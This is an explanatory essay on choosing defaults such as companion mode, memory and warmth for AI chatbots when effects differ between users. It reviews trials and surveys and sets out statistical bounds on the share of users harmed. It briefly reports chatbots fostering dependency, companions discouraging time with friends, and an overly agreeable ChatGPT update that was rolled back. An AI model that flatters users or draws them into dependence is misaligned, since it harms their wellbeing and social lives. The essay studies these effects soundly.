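# Choosing AI defaults when a feature helps some users and seriously harms others

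## What is the problem with one default for everyone?

A default is the setting a user gets without choosing. In an AI chatbot, for example, defaults determine whether the system remembers earlier conversations and how affectionately it writes. People tend to keep the defaults, so whoever sets them largely determines what most users experience. This is mostly harmless when a feature benefits everyone about equally, but choosing a default becomes hard when the feature helps many people and seriously harms a few, as warm, companion-like chatbots with long memories may do.

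Suppose a company adds "companion mode" to its chatbot, an affectionate persona that remembers what the user told it months ago. In this invented example, 950 of 1,000 users each gain 1 unit of welfare and the other 50 each lose 15. The gains total 950 units and the losses 750, for a net gain of 200, or an average of 0.2 per user. A company that looked only at the average would turn the feature on for everyone, even though one user in twenty would lose 15 times as much as each of the others gains.

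No user in the example experiences the average effect, since each is at either +1 or −15. The average is also sensitive to how many users are harmed. If companion mode harmed 63 users in 1,000 instead of 50, the total would drop to −8, and the company would leave the feature off by the same reasoning. Adding up the units assumes that one person's gain can cancel another's loss, which many people would reject when the loss is severe.

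### One average, many patterns

A user's welfare response is a number that measures how much better or worse their life goes with the feature than without it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines harm in a similar way, but makes two comparisons, one with a world without the AI companion and one with a world where the companion is more responsibly designed. The second test is more demanding, because a user might be better off with companion mode than without it, but worse off than with a version that did not jealously discourage evenings with friends. Welfare response uses only the first comparison, which fits a choice between on and off.

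Nobody can observe a user's welfare response directly, because no user lives through the same months both with and without the feature. A randomised trial instead gives the feature to a randomly chosen group of participants and withholds it from the rest. The difference between the two groups' mean outcomes estimates the average effect, which is the mean welfare response over all users.

The same average effect can come from very different patterns of individual effects. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) shows four graphs that all have an average effect of 0.1. In the first, everybody gains exactly 0.1, and in the second, gains range from zero to 0.2. In the third, effects vary widely on both sides of zero, and in the fourth, most people have no effect while a few have a large one. The paper also gives the medical example of a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%,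 a benefit of 25 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, the drug may have saved 250 and killed none, or saved 350 and killed 100. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* describes the extreme case, in which two groups of equal size respond in exactly opposite ways and the average effect tends to zero, however large the trial and however good its data.

Companion mode has the same property. The table compares it with two other invented features that have the same average. The middle feature's effects follow a bell curve with the same spread (standard deviation) as companion mode's, so a company that knew only the average and the spread could not tell the two apart.

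| Pattern of welfare responses | Average effect | Worse off, per 1,000 users | Losing 15 or more, per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bell curve around 0.2 | +0.2 | about 477 | practically none |
| Companion mode | +0.2 | 50 | 50 |

The two lower rows show varying effects, meaning that the effect on welfare differs between people. Researchers call these "heterogeneous treatment effects", which *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* (Gabler, Duan and colleagues, 2009) explains as some patients benefiting more or less than the trial average. Only companion mode shows a bimodal response, a distribution with two separate peaks, one for people who gain and one for people who lose.

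Evidence that effects vary from person to person is much easier to find than evidence that they cluster around separate peaks. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked teenagers how they felt six times a day for a week. After passive social media use, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. These percentages suggest that effects vary, but they don't show how many peaks there are, because an analyst can cut any smooth spread into the same three bins. They are also associations, and they concern feelings in the moment, which are only part of how well a life goes. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) sorted 404 regular users of AI companions into seven profiles, some apparently helped and some at risk.

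The second peak may matter less to the choice of default than one would expect. If harm trailed off gradually in a long tail, and 50 users in 1,000 still lost heavily, the company would face much the same problem. Two distinct clusters would mainly give more reason to hope that some identifiable trait divides the users. With a smooth spread, any cut-off between "safe" and "at risk" will misclassify people close to it.

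An average effect also depends on which people it averages over, as Gelman and colleagues stress. If the same companion mode were used in an app where 100 users in 1,000 respond badly, the gains would be 900 and the losses 1,500, and the average would fall from +0.2 to −0.6. The default that looked right for the first user base would be wrong for the second. This matters because companion-like features now appear in products with quite different users.

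### Companion apps and general assistants

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) defines an AI companion as conversational AI that offers social companionship, as a friend, mentor, family member or romantic partner. Replika, one of the best-known apps, can project the companion into the user's room through augmented reality. Another app, Nika AI, generates a journal entry once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, in which the companion recounts the conversation and describes its feelings about it.

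The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, according to a count cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). Replika went from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, according to *Digital Companionship* (2025). Knox and colleagues cite an estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

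People also seek companionship from general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. In a 2025 global survey cited in *Playing Games with My Heart*, 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. *Digital Companionship* notes that users of assistants tend to keep a clearer boundary between themselves and the software and to treat the exchange as a transaction. But companions and assistants increasingly run on the same agent architectures, according to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), which distinguishes companions by their relational purpose and the configurations that serve it. A company may therefore be choosing defaults for a companion even if it never meant to build one.

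### The vocabulary of defaults

An opt-out feature is on until the user turns it off. ChatGPT's memory, for example, is on by default, according to Popular Science, and users can turn it off in the settings. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The same feature can have different defaults in different products. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI leaves "improved memory" off by default. This version keeps updating a summary of the user from past chats, and OpenAI's agreement on protected health information does not cover it.

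An opt-in feature is off until the user turns it on. For example, OpenAI offers several ChatGPT personalities, and the default is "clear and neutral". The warm, chatty "Friendly" personality applies only if the user selects it.

An active choice has no default, and the user must answer before going on. Companion mode could open with a screen that requires the user to pick either "remember our conversations" or "start fresh each time", with neither preselected. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close. Before such a chat starts, the user can choose whether it draws on existing memories, and cannot change the choice later. But this is not quite an active choice, because the user can ignore the question.

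The form of the question matters because people tend to stay with defaults. *Defaults and Decisions* analyses 8.6 million tipping decisions in New York taxis and separates the effort of overriding a suggested tip from the disadvantage of giving a tip other than one's ideal. The interaction of the two accounts for 84% of the tendency to stay with the default, and neither could sustain it alone. Tipping in a taxi is very different from having a relationship with a chatbot, so the percentage should not be applied there. But with chatbots too, even a small effort might keep people on a setting when they have no strong sense that it is wrong for them.

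Friction is time, effort or thought that a designer deliberately requires before a choice takes effect. Screening means using what is already known about a user to choose their default. ChatGPT uses both to handle age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system screens users by signals such as the topics they raise, the hours at which they chat and the age of the account. If these suggest that a user is under 18, the account moves to a version with extra protections, including less romantic roleplay. An adult whom the system has misjudged can leave this version by showing a live selfie or a government ID to an outside verification company. This requirement adds friction to leaving the protected version but not to staying in it.

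A check-in is a question or measurement repeated during use to find out whether the feature is harming a particular user. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI introduced a pop-up for long sessions that begins "Just checking in" and asks whether it is a good time for a break. The two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The pop-up resembles a check-in, but OpenAI can't learn from either answer whether the user is worse off. For companion mode, a fuller version might involve asking users every few weeks whether they are seeing friends less often, and comparing their answers over time.

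### Manner as a default

Settings pages show only some of the defaults a company has set. Training also determines how warm a model is and whether it tends to claim feelings or avoid claiming them. These traits are defaults too, because users get them from the first reply without choosing them.

ChatGPT lets users adjust a few of its defaults. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a Warmth menu whose options are More, Default and Less. Default is preselected, and OpenAI chose how warm it is, but the menu doesn't show the level. The other characteristics cover enthusiasm, formatting and emojis, and none of them controls whether the model claims to have feelings.

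AI developers use the word "default" for trained behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on how its models should behave, calls defaults "overridable starting points" and contrasts them with hard rules that no user can change. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses the term for how Claude behaves "absent other instructions". Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the business's limits. So when a companion app runs on a general model, two companies may have shaped how it behaves before the user types anything.

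A trained default can also change without the user deciding to change it. OpenAI wants only explicit instructions to override truthfulness, but it designs tone and style to be "implicitly steerable", so they can shift in response to the conversation. Someone who writes affectionately might get a warmer model without changing any settings. Users also get the behaviour of the released model, which can differ from the default described in OpenAI's document. OpenAI acknowledges that training sometimes teaches behaviour it did not intend, and in 2025 it rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable.

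There is also no obviously neutral default. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes experiments that varied a model's relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning anything that invites a bond, such as claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. The experimenters could increase this behaviour or reduce it to the point of avoidance. A developer has to release a model at some point on that scale.

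### Three decisions

A company ready to release companion mode has to decide whether the feature starts on, starts off, or requires each user to make an active choice. It also has to decide how much friction to add to switching the feature on and to switching it off, and how to track its effects on people over months of use. All three decisions depend on who the 50 are and whether anyone can identify them.

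The default matters mainly because the 50 users whom companion mode harms may not know who they are. A person whom it slowly draws away from friends may enjoy it a great deal, and so could be the most likely to leave it on, or to turn it on if it is off by default. If the 50 knew who they were, the company could leave the mode on, they would turn it off, and the total would rise from 200 units to 950.

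Friction burdens every user. If a waiting period before activation takes a tenth of a unit of benefit from each of the 1,000 users, the total loss is 100 units. To be worthwhile, it must then keep at least seven of the 50 at-risk users from activating the feature, assuming it deters none of the other 950. Whether it does better than that depends on whether the people it stops are the people at risk. The same waiting period before deactivation would keep the 50 exposed to harm for longer.

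The company could screen users and set more than one default if something visible beforehand separates the two groups. Gelman and colleagues draw this situation in their second set of four graphs, where the effect rises, levels off or peaks along a trait that researchers can measure before treatment. If the effect of companion mode instead varies unpredictably, as in their first set, everyone has to start from the same default, and the company can find the 50 only by watching what happens to them.

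A company would then have to measure the right outcome. In the experiment with the dial, relationship-seeking AI made people feel better in the moment than relationship-avoiding AI did. This advantage shrank over repeated sessions, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports no discernible average effect on emotional or social health after a month. A company that asked users about their mood at the end of each chat would have seen the short-term improvement but learned little about their longer-term emotional or social health.

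## Do AI companions really help some people and harm others?

The 950 people who gain from companion mode and the 50 who lose by it are invented. Several randomised trials have tested real companions and companion-like chatbots. Most found little or no average effect over a few weeks, but they provide much less evidence about how much the effects vary between individuals. Surveys of existing companion users cover heavier use and longer periods, but these people chose to use companions, and lonely users may have been just as lonely before they started.

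### A month with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, describes the largest of these trials. The trial adjusted relationship-seeking behaviour with a steering vector, a direction in the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector made the model's replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal. This method kept the assigned style stable. In simulated tests, when a user asked for a different style, models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

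The team recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one of five model settings, from strongly relationship-avoiding to strongly relationship-seeking. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 adults had a single session and answered the same health questions about a month later.

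Participants found the relationship-seeking models more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but only 4 points in the twentieth. They also became more attached to the relationship-seeking models. They reported more sadness when each week's conversations ended (by 6 points) and, by the end of the month, a stronger intention to seek AI companionship (also by about 6 points). At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model rather than leave at once.

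Relationship-seeking AI did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health compared with relationship-avoiding AI. The team measured depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connectedness before and after the month. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 in favour of relationship-seeking AI (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, so even a small average benefit or harm from a month of relationship-seeking AI is unlikely, at least for ten-minute conversations among the general public.

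The month-long trial compared a warm manner with a cold one, which is useful to a company deciding what manner to train into a model. But everyone in the trial talked with an AI, so it can't show whether participants would have been better off with no chatbot. The single-session group provides a rough comparison. People who discussed policy for a month ended in slightly better emotional health than that group, while people who discussed their feelings ended about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations took up time that participants could have spent on something more beneficial. However, the team did not assign people at random between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

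Companion mode combines affection with long memory, so the result for memory is relevant here. Participants easily noticed when the model remembered them, and they saw it as slightly more of a friend. Memory had no detectable effect on their health or on how engaging they found the model. However, a month of short chats gives a model little to remember, and the effect might be different after several years of users confiding in it.

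Appeal and attachment both peaked at the moderately relationship-seeking setting, +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1, and were lower at the maximum. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored about +0.28, slightly closer to the setting that produced the most attachment than to the unsteered Llama model at zero. A company that releases a typical recent model without adjusting its warmth has therefore chosen a fairly warm default.

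### Wanting more while liking less

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure someone takes in an experience, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but people addicted to drugs or gambling may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. In milder and more common cases, the activity takes time away from sleep, exercise or company.

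To look for this pattern in individuals, the team estimated two trends for each participant. For liking, they used participants' ratings after every session of how likeable and engaging the model was. For wanting, they used a single weekly question about how sad participants felt that the week's conversations were over. They then sorted participants into four profiles based only on whether each trend rose or fell.

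| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the model more while liking it less showed what the team calls signals of dependency formation. This profile was about 4 percentage points more common among people who talked with a relationship-seeking model than among those who talked with a relationship-avoiding one, because the relationship-seeking model produced one extra case for every 23 people. The effect was larger, at about 9 percentage points or one extra case for every 11 people, when the team compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model to policy discussions with a relationship-avoiding one.

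Epidemiologists call such a figure the "number needed to harm", but the definition of the profile doesn't include a person's health, work or friendships. It also doesn't take into account the size of the trends, so someone whose enjoyment fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone whose enjoyment collapsed. If warmth shifted everyone's trends very slightly, people already near the dividing line would cross it, and the count would rise even though no one had changed much. The figure therefore does not imply that one user in 23 is a distinct, susceptible type.

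Another weakness of the measure of wanting is that it rests on four weekly answers, and the average rise came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The rise may reflect the kind of sadness many people feel at the end of a holiday or a good television series, without being dependent on it.

The comparison group gives the clearest reason for caution. The ratio of one in 11 and the team's odds ratio of 1.70 for the same comparison imply that about 18% of the people who debated UK policy with a relationship-avoiding model also had the "dependency" profile. It is hard to believe that nearly one in five of them was becoming dependent on such a chatbot, so much of the 23.0% is probably ordinary fluctuation in people's answers.

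The increase deserves more weight than the total because it came from random assignment. The evidence is modest for relationship-seeking behaviour alone (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test) and stronger for its combination with emotional conversation (p = 0.002). Warmth and intimate topics seem to move some people towards a pattern that could precede dependence, but four weeks of data can't show whether any of them later come to harm.

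### Companions compared with other company

Some trials compare an AI companion with something other than another chatbot, which is closer to the choice between having the feature on or off. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In one experiment, participants rated their loneliness before and after a single session. Talking with an AI companion reduced it about as much as interacting with another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, the companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week.

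To find the source of the relief, the same researchers compared an empathetic companion with an unempathetic assistant and a simple bot limited to basic tasks. The chatbot's conversational performance helped explain the relief, as did, especially, users' feeling of being heard. If so, a company can't remove the warmth and expect to keep the benefit. Participants also underestimated how much a companion would help, which suggests that some people who would benefit from an opt-in feature might never try it.

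A two-week trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues was less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly paired fellow student, chat with an AI, or write a one-sentence journal entry each day. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around 9%. The chatbot did no better than the journal, even though the researchers had designed it to be an ideal supportive friend.

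Both sets of results can be right. De Freitas and colleagues' single-session experiment measured loneliness immediately before and after a conversation, while Li and colleagues looked for a change over two weeks. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening but leave the person no less lonely two weeks later. Kirk's trial is consistent with this. Just after a conversation, relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding AI, but it left their emotional health unchanged over the month. De Freitas and colleagues also found consistent relief over a week, which falls between these time scales.

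The alternatives also matter. First-semester students live among hundreds of potential friends, and a texting partner might become a friend. For someone who is housebound or lives far from other people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot might be closer to journaling. Li's trial gives no reason to expect the supportive chatbot to reduce loneliness more than journaling would, but also no sign that two weeks of using it made students lonelier than journaling did.

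Another trial also found little average effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or to a control group playing word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

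This trial contains a hint that effects vary from person to person. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. The control group did not show this pattern. But participants reported the effects themselves, and the researchers did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as humanlike, so the difference could come from other traits of the people who tend to see it that way.

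*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, assigned each participant one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (open-ended, non-personal or personal), which made nine groups. The revised version of the paper reports that these assignments had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. Since all nine groups used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none.

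Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But the researchers assigned only the kind of chatbot and conversation, and participants decided how much to use it. Someone who was having a bad month might have used the chatbot more because of it. The finding is a reason to watch heavy users, but it doesn't show that they would have felt better if they had used the chatbot less.

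### Who does worse among existing users

Every survey of companion users has the same difficulty, but surveys can at least describe which users are doing badly. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, mentors, romantic partners and other personas. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories totaling more than 460,000 messages.

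One of the main findings was that users who engaged more intensively with chatbots reported higher well-being. The intensity scale covers time spent, the number of chatbots a person uses, emotional connection, and the place of chatbots in daily routines. Chatbots may improve these people's lives, but contented people may also give more enthusiastic answers to all kinds of questions. The association did not appear in the analysis based on donated chats, although that sample was much smaller.

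People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people in relationships. The researchers also found lower well-being when they identified companionship from users' descriptions of their chatbots or from the chats themselves. This consistency matters because only 11.8% of people in the survey selected companionship from a list as their main purpose, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship.

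Among people who used chatbots mainly for purposes other than companionship, more intense users reported higher well-being. Among those who used them mainly for companionship, heavy users reported about the same well-being as light users (the coefficients, 0.30 and −0.31, nearly cancel). More worryingly, companionship users who were more willing to confide in chatbots reported lower well-being than those who were less willing. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions, so both need confirmation.

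Self-selection could explain much of the link between companion use and low well-being. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and more willing to confide in them. Of the most revealing conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these users would presumably have reported low well-being even without the app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run in either direction.

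The survey offers no evidence that companions are most useful to people who have few friends. Having a small social circle was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree among companionship users as among everyone else. If companions were making up for missing friends, the link should have been weaker among companionship users. A single survey can't settle the matter, because the isolated people who turned to a companion might have been worse off to begin with than those who did not.

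When the researchers asked users how chatbots had influenced them, many mentioned emotional support, less loneliness and better moods. Users also described excessive use, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people. These answers are the survey's only direct reports of what people believe the app did to them, and they are accurate only if users guessed correctly how their lives would have gone without it.

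In a later study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. None of the three measures of initial engagement (intensity, companionship use and self-disclosure) directly predicted well-being a year later, after accounting for initial well-being and later engagement. But the researchers found small indirect associations, of −0.02 to −0.03 in standardised units. People who engaged more at the start tended to engage more a year later, and people who engaged more at that point reported lower well-being.

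The researchers attribute much of this link to chatbots displacing time with other people. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. This could plausibly explain how a companion does gradual harm. But all three measures come from the second survey. Someone who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern.

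Dropout adds to the uncertainty. About 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, many because they had left the platform where they were recruited. Those who returned tended to have reported lower well-being and less intense use at the start. Contented heavy users were therefore especially likely to drop out, and their later answers would have been the most useful for judging whether heavy use can go well. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but this can't fully replace the missing answers.

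### One peak or two?

None of these studies measured how users' welfare responses were distributed, so none can show directly whether the distribution is bimodal, with one peak for users who benefit and another for users who are harmed. Several studies sorted users into groups, but these groups are easy to mistake for peaks.

Liu and colleagues grouped regular companion users into seven profiles based on usage patterns, loneliness and problematic use, with names such as "Well-Adjusted Moderate", "Socially Challenged Frequent" and "Fulfilled Dependent". Because loneliness helped define the profiles, some were bound to be lonelier than others, regardless of the chatbots' effects. In a separate model, the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. Someone can also depend on a companion and be content with it, at least for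 now, as the "Fulfilled Dependent" label suggests.

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed data from 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used conversational AI socially. They used latent profile analysis, which assumes that the population is a mixture of a fixed number of types and estimates the types that best account for people's answers. The answers concerned five aspects of the relationship: how useful the AI was, how enriching the exchanges felt, how in tune the user and the AI seemed, how much the user thought the AI could feel, and how much the AI had become part of the user's sense of self.

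The analysis produced five profiles, which Sahandi and Banks interpret as stages along one continuum. The stages range from treating the AI as little more than an object (8.3% of users) to having an intimate bond with it (6.5%). The most bonded users were the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 among the most detached. But most of the differences between profiles were not statistically significant, and the profiles accounted for only about 4% of the variation in loneliness. The profiles were much more strongly related to whether users felt the AI met their need for closeness.

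This result seems to conflict with the lower well-being that Zhang and colleagues found among companionship users, but the two studies used different samples and measures. About three-quarters of Sahandi and Banks's participants named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Sahandi and Banks also used a companionship scale whose underlying definition requires the connection to be "subjectively positive". Someone with an intense but miserable attachment would probably score low on it, so the study was unlikely to find a harmed group at the intimate end even if one existed.

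| Work | What the researchers sorted | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Attitudes to AI before the study | 2 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Direction of "liking" and "wanting" | 4 |
| Sahandi and Banks | Kind of relationship with the AI | 5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Usage, loneliness and problematic use | 7 |

The number of groups depends heavily on what researchers sort and how they sort it. Kirk has four profiles because each of two trends can go up or down. Sahandi and Banks tested solutions with up to nine profiles. Nine scored best on one standard criterion and six on another, but they chose five because the sixth only split existing groups. That was a sensible way to describe users, but it isn't evidence that they fall into five separate groups.

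The only result that divides people into two groups concerns their attitudes toward AI. Before the study began, Kirk and colleagues sorted their participants into sceptics (44%) and enthusiasts (56%) by their views on how humanlike AI should be and whether people should have relationships with it. These groups describe what participants already thought about AI, not how the model affected them. Accounting for group membership did not change the trial's main results.

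There is only moderate evidence that AI companions affect people differently, and nobody has yet shown a bimodal response. Users describe sharply different experiences, and the link between chatbot use and well-being varies with the purpose of use. Most of this evidence is correlational, and the trials reveal little about which people respond differently. The small average effects in those trials are also compatible with either one peak or two. For companion mode, a smooth spread with a long tail of harm is at least as plausible as a separate cluster of 50 people.

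### Harm too rare for a trial to detect

Severe harm to a small group can leave a trial's average almost unchanged. Suppose relationship-seeking AI lowered emotional health by a full standard deviation in 1% of users and had no effect on the rest. The average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, well inside the interval of ±0.05 that Kirk and colleagues report. If 4% of users were harmed that much, the average would fall by 0.04, still within the interval.

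Rarer harms would probably not appear at all. If a companion caused a suicidal crisis in one user in 10,000 each month, a month-long trial of 2,000 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case, while a service with 10 million active users would cause 1,000 a month. Even if the trial did include a case, the researchers could hardly tell whether the companion caused it, since some people have such crises anyway.

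The trials also tend to leave out the people and circumstances that cause the most concern. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, limited conversations to a few minutes a day and monitored participants' welfare throughout. Only 4% of participants had already been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support. Everyone had a button for reporting harm, and participants pressed it only for technical problems. This is reassuring about short, supervised conversations, but a teenager who talks with a companion alone for hours every night is in a very different situation. Zhang and colleagues' surveys covered longer and heavier use, but also included only adults.

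The evidence on the most severe cases comes from outside the trials. Kirk and colleagues point to lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and to recent reports of mental health crises. These cases are reason enough to take severe harm seriously, but they don't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar users came to no harm, and the companion's role in any one case may be disputed. Rare but very large benefits are just as hard to detect. Kirk and colleagues also cite evidence that AI companions have eased some users' suicidal thoughts, and a trial of 2,000 people could easily miss a life that a companion saved.

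## How can harm to a minority be found when the average looks fine?

A randomised trial can set limits on the fraction harmed, the share of users who end up worse off with companion mode than without it. Even a perfect trial would not reveal exactly how many users were harmed, because it shows only one of each user's two potential outcomes, with the feature on or off. Recruiting more people doesn't help, since one outcome is missing for each of them too.

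### Limits on the fraction harmed

Suppose a company gives companion mode to a random half of a very large group and records whether each user's well-being falls seriously within six months. This happens to 10% of users in each half, so the average effect on this outcome is zero. The table shows three populations of 1,000 users each that would all produce this result.

| Type of user | No one affected | Outcomes on and off unrelated | Most harm possible |
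|---|---|---|---|
| Does well either way | 900 | 810 | 800 |
| Does badly either way | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Does badly only with the feature (harmed) | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Does badly only without it (helped) | 0 | 90 | 100 |

In every column, 100 users do badly with the feature on and 100 with it off, so the trial would give the same result for all three populations.

Counting outcomes puts limits on how many users the feature harms. With the feature on, the users with bad outcomes are those who do badly either way and those the feature harms. With it off, they are those who do badly either way and those the feature would have helped. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves the number harmed minus the number helped, so the number harmed must be at least that difference. It also can't exceed the number of bad outcomes with the feature on or the number of good outcomes with it off, because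 every harmed user does badly with the feature and would do well without it.

- Lower bound: max(0, P(bad | on) − P(bad | off))
- Upper bound: min(P(bad | on), P(good | off))

In the example, the lower bound is 10% − 10% = 0, and the upper bound is the smaller of 10% and 90%. The fraction harmed is therefore between 0 and 10%.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that no analysis can narrow these limits without further information or assumptions. A trial can determine the exact fraction of users harmed only in the special case where users with the same known traits all have the same outcome in at least one arm. The paper is partly about A/B tests, in which online platforms compare two versions of a product.

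### What splitting the users reveals

Splitting users by a known trait can still narrow the range. Suppose the company recorded before the trial which users were socially isolated, and they make up a fifth of users. Their rate of bad outcomes rises from 20% to 32% with companion mode, while everyone else's falls from 7.5% to 4.5%. The table applies the two formulas to each group separately, again per 1,000 users.

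| Group | Users | Bad outcomes, off | Bad outcomes, on | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 200 | 40 | 64 | 24 | 64 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 60 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 24 | 100 |

The lower bound has risen from zero to 2.4%, so the company now knows that companion mode harms at least 24 users in 1,000, even though the overall rate of bad outcomes has not changed. The upper bound is still 10%, because in each group it equals the number of bad outcomes with the feature on, and those outcomes add up to 100 however the company divides the users.

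The company still doesn't know which users the feature harmed. Of the 64 isolated users who do badly with it on, it may have harmed anywhere from 24 to all 64. As Kallus notes, the groups with a negative average effect are a reasonable place to start looking, but they don't identify the individuals.

Kallus tested the method on a real experiment in France that measured whether unemployed people found work within six months when given standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The lower bound on the fraction harmed by this change was zero when the analysis left out background traits, but above zero when it included them, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people must therefore have missed out on a job because of the change. The traits were not especially informative,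 and the bounds stayed wide.

Traits that predict outcomes better would narrow the bounds on the share harmed. In a simulation where Kallus gradually increased how well traits predicted outcomes, the bounds narrowed from 0–50% to a single point at 25%. A company therefore has a reason to collect a few good predictors before a trial, even if it doesn't plan to set different defaults for different users.

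Well-being is usually measured as a score, and similar bounds exist for scores. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds that compare the two groups at every possible threshold. If 12% of users score below 30 with the feature on and only 9% do with it off, the feature must have lowered the scores of at least 3% of users. The largest such gap at any threshold is the lower bound on the share of users harmed.

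Yan and colleagues also separate direct harm from indirect harm. A companion might comfort a user directly but reduce the time they spend with friends, and the two effects can cancel out. In the paper's extreme example, no one is worse off overall, yet the direct effect harms half the population and the indirect effect harms the other half. A company that found such a pattern might be able to keep the comfort and redesign whatever takes users away from their friends. But separating the effects requires strong assumptions, including that nothing unmeasured affects both the time with friends and the final outcome.

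### Narrower limits and their assumptions

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, narrow the bounds by making an assumption about the correlation between each person's two potential outcomes. It often seems safe to assume that this correlation isn't negative, since patients in poor health tend to do worse whichever treatment they get. In the companion example, this assumption lowers the upper bound from 10% to 9%, or to about 8.5% after splitting off the isolated users. If the correlation were at least 0.5 within both groups, the upper bound would fall to 4.4%. No trial can confirm that correlation, because nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person.

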